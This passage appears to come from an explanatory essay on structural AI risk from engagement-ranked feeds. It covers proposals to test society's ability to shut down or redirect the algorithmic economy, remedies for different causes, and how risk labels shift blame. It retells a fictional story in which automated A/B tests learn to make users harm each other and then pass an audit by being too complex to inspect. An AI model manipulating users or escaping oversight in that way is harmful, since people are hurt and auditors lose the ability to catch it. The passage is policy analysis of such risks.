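Critch and Russell suggest filling that gap with one or more institutions that oversee what they call the algorithmic economy and regularly assess whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it. These assessments would test people's ability to make corrections before they urgently need it. For example, a regulator could require every large platform to run without engagement ranking for a week and measure what broke.

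Examining companies one at a time might not be enough. In a fictional story by Critch and Russell, a company's automated A/B tests learn to make users create problems for each other that only the company's products can solve. Worried employees complain, and one brings in outside auditors, but the testing system is too complicated for the auditors to understand, and no law requires the company to make it understandable. The auditors find no fault, and the company keeps growing. The story shows how a harmful system could pass an inspection without deceiving anyone.

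The remedy also depends on the cause of the problem. If owners are using feeds to gain power, a government could break up the companies, restrict who may own them or give users a say in the ranking. If procedures are to blame, it would make more sense to change what managers' bonuses depend on and who can veto a correction. If competition is to blame, a new owner would face the same pressure as the old one, so only a rule that binds all competitors would help. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think such coordinated changes are often the most effective response to a structural risk and sometimes the only one. They also warn that these changes are much harder between countries, because no higher authority can enforce them on governments.

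Labels also affect who gets blamed. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says that when a product goes wrong, "accident" sounds to him like an accusation, because people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was at fault. A company whose feed causes harm therefore has a reason to prefer the structural label. Another commenter describes a middle category for negligent harms that nobody intended, and harm from the feeds of a company that ignored its own researchers would fit that category.

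A rule that binds every platform would make it easier to assign blame. While companies compete freely, outsiders can't easily tell whether a manager is unable to change the feed or unwilling to. Once every company has to make the same change, one that still fights it can no longer claim that it only fears losing users to rivals.
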